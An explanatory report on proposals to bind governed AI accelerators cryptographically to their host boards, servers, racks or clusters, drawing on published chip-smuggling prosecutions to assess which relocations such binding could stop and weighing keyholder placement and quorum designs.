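# Binding AI accelerators to their host systems to stop relocation of governed chips

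## What it means to bind an accelerator to its host

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, most often a data-center graphics processor (GPU). The term here also covers the processor's memory and the module that carries it. Binding (or pairing) an accelerator means tying it cryptographically to a particular piece of hardware, its host, so that it runs only while that host is present. The host may be a circuit board, a server, a rack or a whole cluster. If someone moves a bound accelerator to a different machine, it stops working or slows down enough to be of little use. Some server processors and smartphone parts already work roughly this way. For AI accelerators, binding is still a proposal, and few people have written about it directly.

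Interest in binding accelerators to their hosts comes from attempts to control where powerful AI chips end up. Here, a chip is governed when a law, licence or agreement restricts its location, owner or use. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that such controls assume somebody can check on the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide either ability.

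An owner may want to move a governed chip because a buyer who cannot get one legally will pay more for it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) described such smuggling as already under way. Thieves have the same incentive. But most moves probably happen for routine reasons, such as a data center closing, a lease ending, a firm selling old equipment, or a part breaking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the failure rate of AI chips in large clusters "non-negligible". A binding obstructs these routine moves too, unless its designers provide for them.

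### The hardware, layer by layer

"Taking a chip out" can mean several things, so we use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 as an example. This rack-sized AI computer went into production in 2026, and NVIDIA describes its parts in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*.

The lowest level is the bare chip, or die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Each Rubin GPU has two compute dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, the carrier that holds the silicon and brings its electrical contacts to the outside. The memory can't be unplugged. Many accelerators have their own module, a small board that holds the package and plugs into a larger baseboard. NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers have long used this design. Vera Rubin merges these two boards into one "superchip", which holds two GPU packages and a general-purpose processor, the Vera CPU. Two superchips go into a compute tray, which most people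 would call the server.

| Layer | In the Vera Rubin NVL72 | Joint to the next layer up |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chip | Two compute dies per GPU | Permanent bonds inside the package |
| Package | The dies plus up to 288 GB of memory | Very probably solder |
| Module and baseboard | One superchip board: two GPUs, one CPU | Connectors to a midplane in the tray |
| Server | Compute tray: two superchips, network cards, an infrastructure processor | Connectors to the rack's spine, quick-release coolant couplings |
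| Rack | 18 compute trays with 72 GPUs, plus switch trays | Network links |
| Cluster | Eight racks with 576 GPUs in NVIDIA's standard unit, often many more | |

The right-hand column matters most for relocation. Manufacturers normally solder large GPU packages to their boards with a grid of solder balls, and there is little reason to expect an exception here. Removing such a package in working order takes controlled heat and proper equipment, and reusing it takes a compatible board. The connections at higher levels are designed to separate easily. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists board-to-board connectors and separate connectors for NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, among the system's components. Tom's Hardware reported a demonstration in which a superchip slid in and out of its track in seconds. NVIDIA calls the tray cable-free, though the same report mentions two cables.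 Even the CPU's memory comes off, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes it as separate modules around the processor.

The smallest unit a technician can remove without desoldering anything is a board with two GPUs and a CPU. Binding the GPU to that board would not prevent the easiest kind of removal, because the GPU and its host would leave together.

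### Keys, signatures and the circuits that hold them

Binding relies on public-key cryptography. A device generates two linked numbers, a secret key sk that should never leave the device and a public key pk that anyone may have. The device uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message m, written s = Sign(sk, m). Someone with only the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The check, Verify(pk, m, s), succeeds only if s was computed from exactly that message with the matching secret key.

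A server can check whether a particular GPU is at the other end of a connector by sending a random number it has never sent before and verifying the GPU's signature on that number. A recorded response from an earlier exchange would fail the check because it contains a signature on a different number.

A public key doesn't show which device it belongs to, though, so somebody has to vouch for that in a signed statement called a certificate. For example, the manufacturer might sign a record linking a public key to the GPU with serial number 4711. The server then needs to store only the manufacturer's public key, instead of a list of every GPU ever sold.

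This protection depends on the secret key staying secret, so the key sits in a root of trust, a small protected circuit that also checks the device's firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware). NVIDIA's H100, an AI GPU two generations older than Rubin, is an example. Ansari, drawing on an earlier RAND report, describes keys that NVIDIA fuses onto the GPU at manufacture and a "secure boot" step that verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before it runs.

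A one-time fuse is a bit of on-chip memory that a circuit can set once and nobody can reset. Fuses can hold a version counter as well as keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes rollback protection, in which a device accepts only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in secure memory. If that value is stored in fuses and has reached five, the device can never run version four again, no matter who requests it or why. This prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known vulnerability.

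Someone with a chip in a laboratory may be able to read out the keys stored on it. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is meant to avoid storing the key at all. The usual textbook example is a block of memory cells that each settle to 0 or 1 at power-on, depending on microscopic manufacturing differences. The resulting pattern is nearly the same each time on one chip but different on every other chip, so the chip can rebuild its key from the pattern at every start instead of storing it. Ansari lists PUFs as a possible way to identify AI chips but relays a warning that their security and feasibility need more research.

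In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose a related method that identifies GPUs by measured hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys, because an adversary with physical access might extract the keys. They report re-identification accuracy of up to 100% in small-scale tests, which is encouraging as a proof of concept. These tests don't show whether the method would work in a governance scheme, which would have to tell apart a vast number of nominally identical chips through years of ageing and changing temperature, while some of their owners tried to fool it.

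Attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and firmware. The signed report typically contains the device's certificate, a digest of the firmware now running, and the random number that the checking party sent. On the H100, a protected area of the server's CPU checks the GPU's report.

The CPU checks the GPU because the commercial concern is that a customer's data might flow into a fake or compromised accelerator. The exchange gives the GPU no reliable information about the machine around it, so a genuine H100 in a smuggler's server can still produce a valid report. Binding also requires the accelerator to check the host, with a consequence if that check fails.

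### Binding and the measures close to it

In the simplest binding, the accelerator stores the host's public key, pk, at enrolment, when the pairing of accelerator and host is first recorded. Later, at each start or at intervals, it sends the host a random number r and receives a signature s. It continues at full speed only if Verify(pk, r, s) succeeds. Other details can vary, but a binding must have a recorded host and a consequence when that host is missing.

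Other proposals for governing chips also relate to relocation, and they are easy to confuse. The differences become clear in a case where someone takes a superchip out of a lawful data center and installs it in a compatible tray in a country where the chip is not allowed.

A serial-number register assigns each chip an identifier and tracks it from fabrication to destruction, which Ansari compares to the accounting of nuclear material. If someone moves a board, the register has no effect on the board itself, and the entry stays wrong until somebody inspects the old site or finds the board at the new one.

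An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence covers a set amount of computational work and is issued for a specific device. The chip's identity doesn't change when it is moved, so the board keeps working until the current licence runs out. The regulator can then stop or slow it by refusing to renew the licence, but must first learn of the move. With a binding, the accelerator detects the absence of its host directly, without outside information.

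In a location check, servers at known places time a chip's signed replies to work out how far away it can be. The check can reveal that the board has gone abroad, but it need not trigger any response. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs a software version, stresses that a chip with this software would keep processing AI workloads as designed even after a move, which helps the group answer fears of a remote kill switch. Other designs combine a location check with a shutdown. Binding, by contrast, reacts to a change of host, even if the chip has moved only one metre into the next rack, and does not detect which country the chip is in.

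Binding is most often confused with a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, all its memory and an auxiliary "guarantee processor" inside a protective housing. If anyone breaks into the housing, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The enclosure does not respond if somebody unplugs the sealed unit and carries it across a border intact, whereas binding acts on a unit that has been removed from its host.

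The two measures depend on each other. The person the binding is meant to stop has physical possession of the circuit that checks it. If that person can rewrite the stored host key or cut the line that halts the chip, the binding is useless. Petrie and Aarne see a similar problem in their own design. They warn that governance hardware added to finished accelerators may be easier for an attacker to decouple than built-in hardware, and they suggest an enclosure as a possible defence.

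Another proposal, the fixed set, comes closer to binding than any of these. Chips in a fixed set can exchange data at high speed only with one another, and their communication outside the set is severely limited. The aim is to stop people from combining many small clusters into one large enough to train a frontier model. A chip removed from its set would lose its fast connections but might still compute on its own, which is enough for many uses. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips should test for unauthorized changes, such as additional chips in the set, and switch themselves off if they find any. If removing a chip counted as such a change, a fixed set would in effect bind each chip to its cluster. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update the list of permitted chips securely so that an operator can replace broken ones.

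### From the 2024 proposals to the present

Nobody seems to have set out to design host binding for governed AI chips, so the idea has to be pieced together from work on related problems, most of it published since January 2024.

In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where applicable, a current licence. The report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the engineering. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed both operating licences and the fixed set, according to O'Gara and colleagues. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a smaller version of the licensing idea as a firmware update, which would be possible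 within about a year on chips that already had the right security features.

A parallel line of work aimed at hardware that rival states could both trust. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) required that there be no practical way to bypass the on-device check without destroying the device, even with sophisticated physical tampering. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) developed the proposal, and by the end of the year CNAS (2024) was urging the US government to fund research on such mechanisms and reward firms that built them in.

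The wording closest to binding comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which says states could have chips "verify their surroundings and lock themselves if tampered with". The features it describes include geolocation, periodic authorization and limits on networking, so "surroundings" seems to mean location and authorization more than the adjacent board. A month later, the flexHEG overview described a binding problem without calling it one. Petrie and colleagues considered putting their device into military systems such as drones, and conceded that making sure nobody could swap it out during a conflict was "a very difficult problem".

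Work since then has mostly concerned how to stop a chip from running and who can do so. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would add at most 400 million transistors, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. A binding could use such blocks to stop a chip from running without its host, but as proposed they check only for a licence.

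The separate ingredients of a binding are already on sale. Data-center GPUs ship with roots of trust, secure boot and attestation, and Intel sells licences that unlock functions on processors the customer already owns. NVIDIA also lists secure boot, firmware authentication and device attestation for the network cards in its Vera Rubin trays, and advertises Vera Rubin as having the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, a protected zone that keeps code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. A rack whose parts can prove their identity to one another is a good starting point for a binding. But these features were built to protect customers' data, and CNAS cautions that commercial security features of this kind are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

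As of October 2026, no chipmaker appears to have announced an AI accelerator that binds itself to a host for governance purposes, and no prototype seems to be public. The best single piece of evidence is Ansari's April 2026 survey, which sorts the literature since 2022 into 20 mechanisms and does not list host binding among them. The nearest entry, chip-level limits on networking, gets the lowest feasibility rating, "speculative". A survey of published proposals would miss a feature that a vendor had agreed privately with a customer or a government, so the absence of host binding is good evidence about the public record but weaker evidence about what is in the firmware.

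## Work out which moves binding can stop

Whether a binding stops a particular relocation depends on which pieces of hardware travel together, and on whether anyone enrolled the accelerator before the trip. There are five main ways to get the use of a governed chip where the rules forbid it:

- Divert the chip before its first installation, so that it goes from a factory or warehouse to the forbidden buyer and never runs at the declared site.
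- Move a complete server with the accelerators still inside.
- Transplant a module, or a baseboard full of modules, into another server.
- Desolder the packaged GPU and mount it on a new board. This is a bare-chip transplant, although the package normally stays intact.
- Leave the chip where it is and use it over the internet.

These can overlap. In most of the smuggling that prosecutors have described, complete servers went to China new, before anyone had installed them elsewhere.

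### Complete servers

The largest known case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

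Workers often assembled the servers in the United States. The servers then went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian buyer, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that anyone removed a GPU from a server along the way.

The defendants also allegedly deceived inspectors by physical means, staging thousands of "dummy" servers (non-working replicas) where the buyer supposedly kept the real ones. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on replicas. Prosecutors also describe a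 "friendly" auditor and false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-center space. Sun has since pleaded guilty (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the claims against them are still allegations.

Later cases look similar. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager, over servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs. ETV Bharat's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports To China* (2026) reported that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. In October, US prosecutors accused Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, of smuggling more than $300 million in servers through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged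 With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* described one of his orders, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each.

### Boards, modules and bare chips

Smugglers have also shipped accelerators without servers. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending NVIDIA GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100 GPUs. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s, so the group allegedly dealt in both whole machines and loose GPUs.

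*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn affidavit, has the most detailed inventory of loose parts. In May 2025, agents detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment from a New Jersey warehouse. It included 91 baseboards with eight H200s each, 20 with eight A100s each, and 31 complete servers. Those 111 baseboards would carry 888 GPUs. There were also 14 boxes of H200 units and 23 baseboards that agents could not identify because someone had altered the labels. The smugglers' list counts some of these items differently. In June, agents found another 85 A100 modules in 26 boxes on a single pallet. They were listed in the paperwork as "PCIE Modules" and "Contactors Controller".

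Before the seizure, an undercover agent watched workers in the warehouse cover NVIDIA's labels with "SANDKYAN" labels, apparently for an invented brand. Fox does not describe anyone removing these boards from working machines. An invoice on one pallet showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s from a US supplier, which looks more like diversion of new stock. Some of the older A100s could have been second-hand, but the affidavit gives no history for them.

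In a related case, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas pleaded guilty to smuggling charges over H100 and H200 GPUs worth $160 million. Law enforcement kept about $100 million worth from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), and about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Covering Katy News also reported that Hsu's shipping papers falsely described the chips as "Computer Servers", which suggests that at least some of them travelled outside servers.

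There is much less evidence of people moving modules into improvised hosts. The H100 is sold both as an SXM module, which plugs into an NVIDIA baseboard, and as a card for the PCIe slots found in most servers and desktop computers. The Tom's Hardware article *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot* reported in March 2024 that a seller on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, was offering an SXM-to-PCIe adapter for about $16. The seller admitted they didn't know whether it was any good. This one listing suggests that a transplanted module may not need a matching NVIDIA baseboard, but it doesn't show that anybody runs smuggled H100s with such an adapter.

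Factories have transplanted bare chips on a large scale, although only from gaming cards. After the United States restricted exports of the GeForce RTX 4090 to China, factories there began moving the card's GPU and memory chips onto new boards, as Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* first reported. The new boards had slimmer coolers better suited to servers. One factory processed about 1,000 gaming cards in November 2023 and more than 4,000 in December, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough commercial accelerators. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* described the same process for the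 newer RTX 5090, based on a video posted to the Chinese site Bilibili.

These factories were making consumer hardware fit into servers. They had no lock to defeat, since the gaming GPUs would have worked on any suitable board. Still, their output shows that desoldering and reusing a large GPU is routine work for a well-equipped shop. A data-center GPU may be harder to handle, and a suitable board is harder to make, but it would be unwise to assume that solder alone keeps an accelerator on its board.

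### Which moves make the accelerator stop

The table assumes an eight-GPU server with modules on a baseboard, as in most of these cases. It assumes that the binding works as designed and that nobody has authorized the move. "Depends" marks cases where the accelerator has no recorded host of that kind yet.

| Move | Host is the board | Host is the server | Host is the rack | Host is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
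| Bare chip onto a new board | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Module onto another baseboard or an adapter | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Baseboard with its GPUs into another server | Runs | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Installed server to another site | Runs | Runs | Stops | Stops |
| Whole rack to another site | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stops |
| Whole cluster to another site | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
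| Remote use | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| New baseboard diverted before installation | Runs | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| New server diverted before installation | Runs | Runs | Depends | Depends |

A Vera Rubin superchip, which is module and baseboard in one, falls under the baseboard rows.

Binding requires the host to respond to the accelerator over a local connection, which keeps the two close together but doesn't limit where the host can be. An export rule requires the accelerator to stay inside a permitted region. Binding helps enforce that rule only if something else keeps the host inside the region, such as a location check or a host too big to move.

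A binding detects when an accelerator is separated from its host, but not when the two move together. The host's signature depends on its secret key and the accelerator's random number, neither of which depends on location. If someone moves a complete server to another country, its accelerators will start up there as they did before.

Binding cannot stop remote use, because nothing moves. A data center can rent its GPUs to a customer in a country that may not import them while every accelerator stays attached to its host. None of the prosecutions above depends on remote use, so they don't show how common it is. But renting out computing power is a normal business, and when the New Jersey group drafted paperwork to get its goods back, it described the use of the servers as "computing power rental".

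### How much of the smuggling binding could have touched

If the published allegations in the Super Micro case are accurate, binding each GPU at the factory to the server it shipped in would not have stopped any of the GPUs from reaching China. They stayed in their original servers, which went to Taiwan, to Southeast Asia and then to China.

Cryptography could have helped with the fake inspections, though. A broker can use a hair dryer to move a serial-number sticker, but he can't move a secret key that way. If inspectors had connected to each server and had its GPUs sign a random number, the replicas could not have produced a valid signature. The connection would have had to be direct, so that a replica could not forward the number to a real server in China. Such attestation works without binding, but only if the inspector is honest.

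A new server does not belong to a rack or cluster yet, so accelerators that will be bound to one need a rule for what to do before enrolment. There are at least two options.

The accelerator could bind to the first host it is connected to. A smuggled server would then complete its binding in a rack in China and would not work anywhere else. This would protect the smuggler's customer against theft but would not stop the smuggling.

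Alternatively, the accelerator could refuse to run until someone authorizes its enrolment at the declared site. This would cover nearly all of the documented smuggling, including that of new servers. But it would depend mostly on the person who gives the authorization, and an activation lock with no host check would stop the same shipments. That person would also face forged documents and false leases like those in the Super Micro indictment. Insiders are another risk. Liaw was a senior vice president and board member of the manufacturer, and Taiwanese prosecutors called the NVIDIA manager in their case the "key figure" responsible for authorizing the release of the B300s.

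Loose parts, the goods that binding chips to a server has some chance of affecting, made up roughly 6 percent of the known smuggling by value. Complete servers came to at least $810 million, with $510 million in the Super Micro case and $300 million in Lui's. Among loose parts that reached China, Hsu's shipments account for about $50 million. The 400 A100s in the Florida case add about $3 million if each was worth $7,800, the unit value implied by Fox's valuation of the 85 loose modules. If all $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro orders went to China, the share of loose parts falls to about 2 percent.

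Counting intercepted goods raises the share of parts to 19 percent, or about $195 million. That includes everything Hsu bought or tried to buy, the whole New Jersey consignment and the 85 modules. The figure is generous because the New Jersey goods included 31 complete servers, and because the sum leaves out the Taiwanese servers and the ten supercomputers in the Florida case, for which the sources give no price.

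Even the 2 to 6 percent overstates what a simple binding would have stopped, because it works only on parts that already have an enrolled host, and no source describes smugglers taking data-center GPUs out of one. If new parts pair with the first host they are installed in, the share is probably close to zero. If pairing requires authorization, a server binding could have covered most of the loose GPUs, but not the new servers that left the factory already paired.

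These percentages come from cases that investigators noticed. Server orders worth $500 million leave bank transfers, shipping records and compliance concerns behind them. A few modules in a suitcase may leave almost no evidence, so parts could make up a larger share of all smuggling than of prosecuted cases. Most governed chips are fairly new and still in their first installation, but the trade in used accelerators may grow as data centers replace them. Binding would matter more in that market, because used accelerators have been removed from hosts they could have been bound to.

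### What binding changes for smugglers and thieves

Supporters of binding could reply that it would be worthwhile even if it didn't stop every move, because it could force smugglers to move larger units, which are harder to hide. The 85 A100 modules that Fox describes fitted on one pallet. To get at least that many, a smuggler would have to take 11 complete servers if the chips were bound to eight-GPU servers, or two racks if they were bound to 72-GPU racks, and would also need the power and cooling to run the racks. A liquid-cooled rack is also harder to pass off as an "adapter" than a small box is.

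This argument is sound for racks but weak for servers. Smugglers already ship servers by the hundred, and the size of the cargo doesn't seem to have deterred them. The New Jersey consignment took up 40 pallets, and three semi-trucks came to collect it, but agents learned of it from information they had received, not because someone noticed its size. Binding chips to servers would mostly push people who smuggle parts towards smuggling whole servers, which the biggest alleged smugglers already prefer.

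Binding might still make buying harder for smugglers, who would need complete servers rather than loose parts. Fewer sellers offer complete servers, and some of them have to check their customers. Under the rules that Taiwanese prosecutors cited, staff must visit the client's site if an order exceeds eight high-end AI servers. Smugglers can fake a site, as the dummy servers show, but that takes money and people and leaves evidence.

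A module that won't run outside its server is also worth little to a thief or an unauthorized buyer, provided the buyer can tell that it is bound. Smugglers seem to check their goods. In the New Jersey case, a logistics company arranged for "engineers" to test and inspect the shipments, and six people later opened every box before the group would pay $1 million to recover the equipment. If buyers like these can plug a module into a test server, or ask whether it has been enrolled, a bound module should sell at a steep discount.

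A binding could also make smuggled machines harder to keep running. NVIDIA says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), so their owners have a reason to strip broken servers for spares. As an illustration, suppose an owner has 100 smuggled eight-GPU servers and 5 percent of the GPUs fail each year, independently. After two years, a given server still has all eight GPUs working with probability 0.95^16, or about 44 percent, so about 44 servers are complete. By moving working GPUs between machines, the owner could fill about 90 servers, but binding each GPU to its server would prevent this and leave only the 44.

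Those two numbers overstate the loss. A server with seven working GPUs can still do useful work, and the same number of GPUs survive in either case. The owner might also find new spares. The New Jersey group's draft paperwork falsely described its modules and H200 cards as maintenance stock. Lawful repair does need unenrolled parts, though, and a smuggler would want the same parts if they pair with the first host they are installed in.

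The cases above mostly concern fraudulent buying, so they offer little evidence about whether binding would stop theft. One hint comes from the New Jersey case, in which smugglers who believed an undercover agent had stolen their goods offered him $1 million to return equipment worth about $30 million. A thief who ransoms accelerators does not need to find another buyer or get the boards running. Binding lowers the resale price of stolen accelerators, but their owner still has the matching servers and may pay to get them back.

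## Choose what to bind to: board, server, rack or cluster

An accelerator can identify a server or rack only by checking a signature, so binding it to a server means binding it to the chip in that server that holds the host's secret key. If a smuggler can unplug that chip and move it with the accelerators, the accelerators will still run in their new location.

A design meant to bind accelerators to a server can easily bind them to a removable card instead. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets technicians monitor and restart the machine remotely. It seems a natural place to store the host's key, and Petrie and Aarne consider it for a related job in their own design. But in some servers this controller is on a plug-in card, so a smuggler could move the card and the GPU baseboard together into another chassis of the same type.

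### Where the key could sit

On an eight-GPU baseboard, a security chip soldered beside the GPU sockets could hold the key. This would stop transplants, but it would also hinder repairs. A technician who suspects a module is faulty may want to test it in a working baseboard, where a bound module wouldn't start. If the security chip fails, eight working modules stop. Binding the Vera Rubin superchip's two GPUs to their board would cause the operator almost no inconvenience, because technicians very probably never separate them. However, it would only stop desoldered GPUs from working on another board.

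For a whole server, the key could sit in a chip soldered to the motherboard, in the processor, or in a network card. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for their guarantee processor because the accelerators' traffic to the wider cluster already passes through it. Amazon's Nitro system already uses such a card as a security boundary between customers. For binding, though, a network card has the same weakness as the plug-in controller. A soldered chip is safer, but replacing a failed motherboard leaves every accelerator in the machine unusable until someone authorizes a re-pairing. Technicians also couldn't move a baseboard into a spare chassis or test it on a bench.

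A rack is mostly a steel frame with power and cooling, so its identity has to come from something installed in it. The switch trays are good candidates because the fast links between the GPUs run through them. With rack binding, technicians need permission to move a tray to the next rack or test it at a repair depot.

A cluster has no single physical part that identifies it. Its key would probably sit in a management server, with backups so that one server failure doesn't disable the whole cluster. But an operator who can make a backup can also ship one to another country along with the accelerators. The accelerators would also reach the key over a network, so an accomplice at the original site could forward messages to a stolen accelerator abroad. A strict deadline for replies would help. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond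 has to come from at most 100 kilometres away.

The table uses the Vera Rubin rack and assumes one keyholder per host, with no backup.

| Host | Possible keyholder | Move it newly catches | GPUs stranded if the keyholder fails | Maintenance it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Security chip on the superchip | GPU desoldered from its board | 2 | Refurbishing boards |
| Server | Chip soldered inside the compute tray | Superchip in another tray | 4 | Swapping superchips between trays |
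| Rack | Switch tray | Compute tray in another rack | 72 | Moving trays between racks, testing them elsewhere |
| Cluster | Management server | Whole rack in another cluster | 576 or more | Splitting or merging clusters |

Larger hosts don't strand more accelerators on average, though they look much riskier in this table. Suppose a cluster has 576 GPUs and each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Server binding needs 144 keyholders, of which an average of 1.44 fail per year, stranding about six GPUs. Rack binding needs eight keyholders. One fails about every 12 years and strands 72 GPUs, which also averages about six per year.

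Operators would probably still prefer the small, regular losses, because a training run can carry on with spares after losing four GPUs but may have to stop after losing a rack. Binding to larger hosts, however, requires fewer backup chips in total. Giving every host a second keyholder takes eight extra chips with rack binding and 144 with server binding.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar trade-off for tamper-resistant enclosures. The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely one will need repair, and for security reasons nobody should open the enclosure. A binding avoids this problem because a technician can open a bound rack and replace one GPU while the others stay enrolled. Their suggested remedy, building in spare accelerators from the start, would still suit a binding. A rack that arrived with four enrolled spares would need no new enrolments until the fifth failure. They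 note that spares are simpler to use in a system like the NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grid networks of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routing.

### One host, an approved list or a quorum

A designer also has to decide how many keyholders must respond. In general, the accelerator stores n public keys and runs if at least k of the matching keyholders return valid signatures.

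One-to-one binding is the case where n and k are both 1. It is simple and strict, and a single failure stops the accelerator.

With an approved list, n is larger but k is still 1. An operator with 100 baseboards could enrol each module with all of them, and technicians could then move modules freely among them. But a smuggler needs only one listed baseboard, which could even be a broken one from a scrap dealer if its security chip still works. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, a problem that O'Gara and colleagues leave open for fixed sets.

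Requiring a quorum of keyholders to respond falls between these extremes and requiring all of them to respond. No published proposal for governed AI chips seems to use a quorum, so this example is only illustrative. In a server with eight GPUs and a management controller, each GPU could store the keys of the other seven GPUs and the controller, and run only if at least six of those eight respond.

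Suppose GPU 3 fails. Each of the other seven GPUs still gets seven answers, six from GPUs and one from the controller, so the server keeps working. A technician installs a replacement. The new GPU's key is not on any list and it has no list of its own, so it stays off until an authorized update replaces GPU 3's key with the new one on the seven old lists and gives the new GPU a list of its eight neighbours. Every GPU then gets eight answers out of eight again. If the operator never gets this update, a second GPU failure leaves the remaining GPUs with six answers each, which is still enough, but a third leaves them with five and they all stop.

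If a thief takes GPU 5 from the original server and installs it elsewhere, it won't run because none of its eight neighbours is there. The seven GPUs left behind each still get seven answers and keep running, so the victim loses one GPU instead of eight.

The next table compares the rules, assuming that each keyholder is out of service 2 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Share of time that absences stop the accelerator | Keyholders a thief must take along |
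|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2% | 1 |
| Any 1 of 8 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.04% | 6 |
| All 8 | 15% | 8 |

So six of eight is both more reliable than one-to-one binding and harder to steal from. Assuming that GPUs fail independently somewhat overstates its reliability, since a power or cooling fault can take out several neighbours at once. The signing circuit also has to work before the rest of the chip does, because all the GPUs start together after a power cut, and if each could sign only once it had permission to run, none would ever start.

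A bigger flaw in this example is that any seven of the nine parts can run together, because each then has six neighbours. A thief who removes the whole baseboard gets eight GPUs with seven neighbours each, and doesn't need the controller. This quorum therefore protects against baseboard theft no better than board binding does.

The remedy is to choose neighbours that are hard to carry off together. In a Vera Rubin rack, each GPU's eight neighbours could sit in eight other compute trays chosen at random. A thief would then have to take at least seven trays to run even one GPU. If the thief took 12 of the 18 trays, each stolen GPU would have, on average, only about five of its eight neighbours. Technicians could still pull any two trays for maintenance without stopping any GPU in the other trays.

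For governed chips, someone other than the owner has to approve a replacement. Letting six neighbours approve it by themselves would be convenient, and would be adequate against thieves. But an owner who wanted to smuggle the accelerators could bring in parts of another server and admit them one by one, until the accelerators ran without any of their original neighbours.

### The fixed set

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set, a known group of chips that O'Gara and colleagues call a pod. The fixed set limits how many chips can work together at high speed, but not where each chip can run. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets as one way for manufacturers to qualify for looser export limits.

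The fixed set targets large training runs because training needs far more communication than using a finished model does. In a common method called data-parallel training, each pod holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the pods must average their gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters), with one gradient value for each parameter. A pod that only answers users' questions mainly needs to receive and send text.

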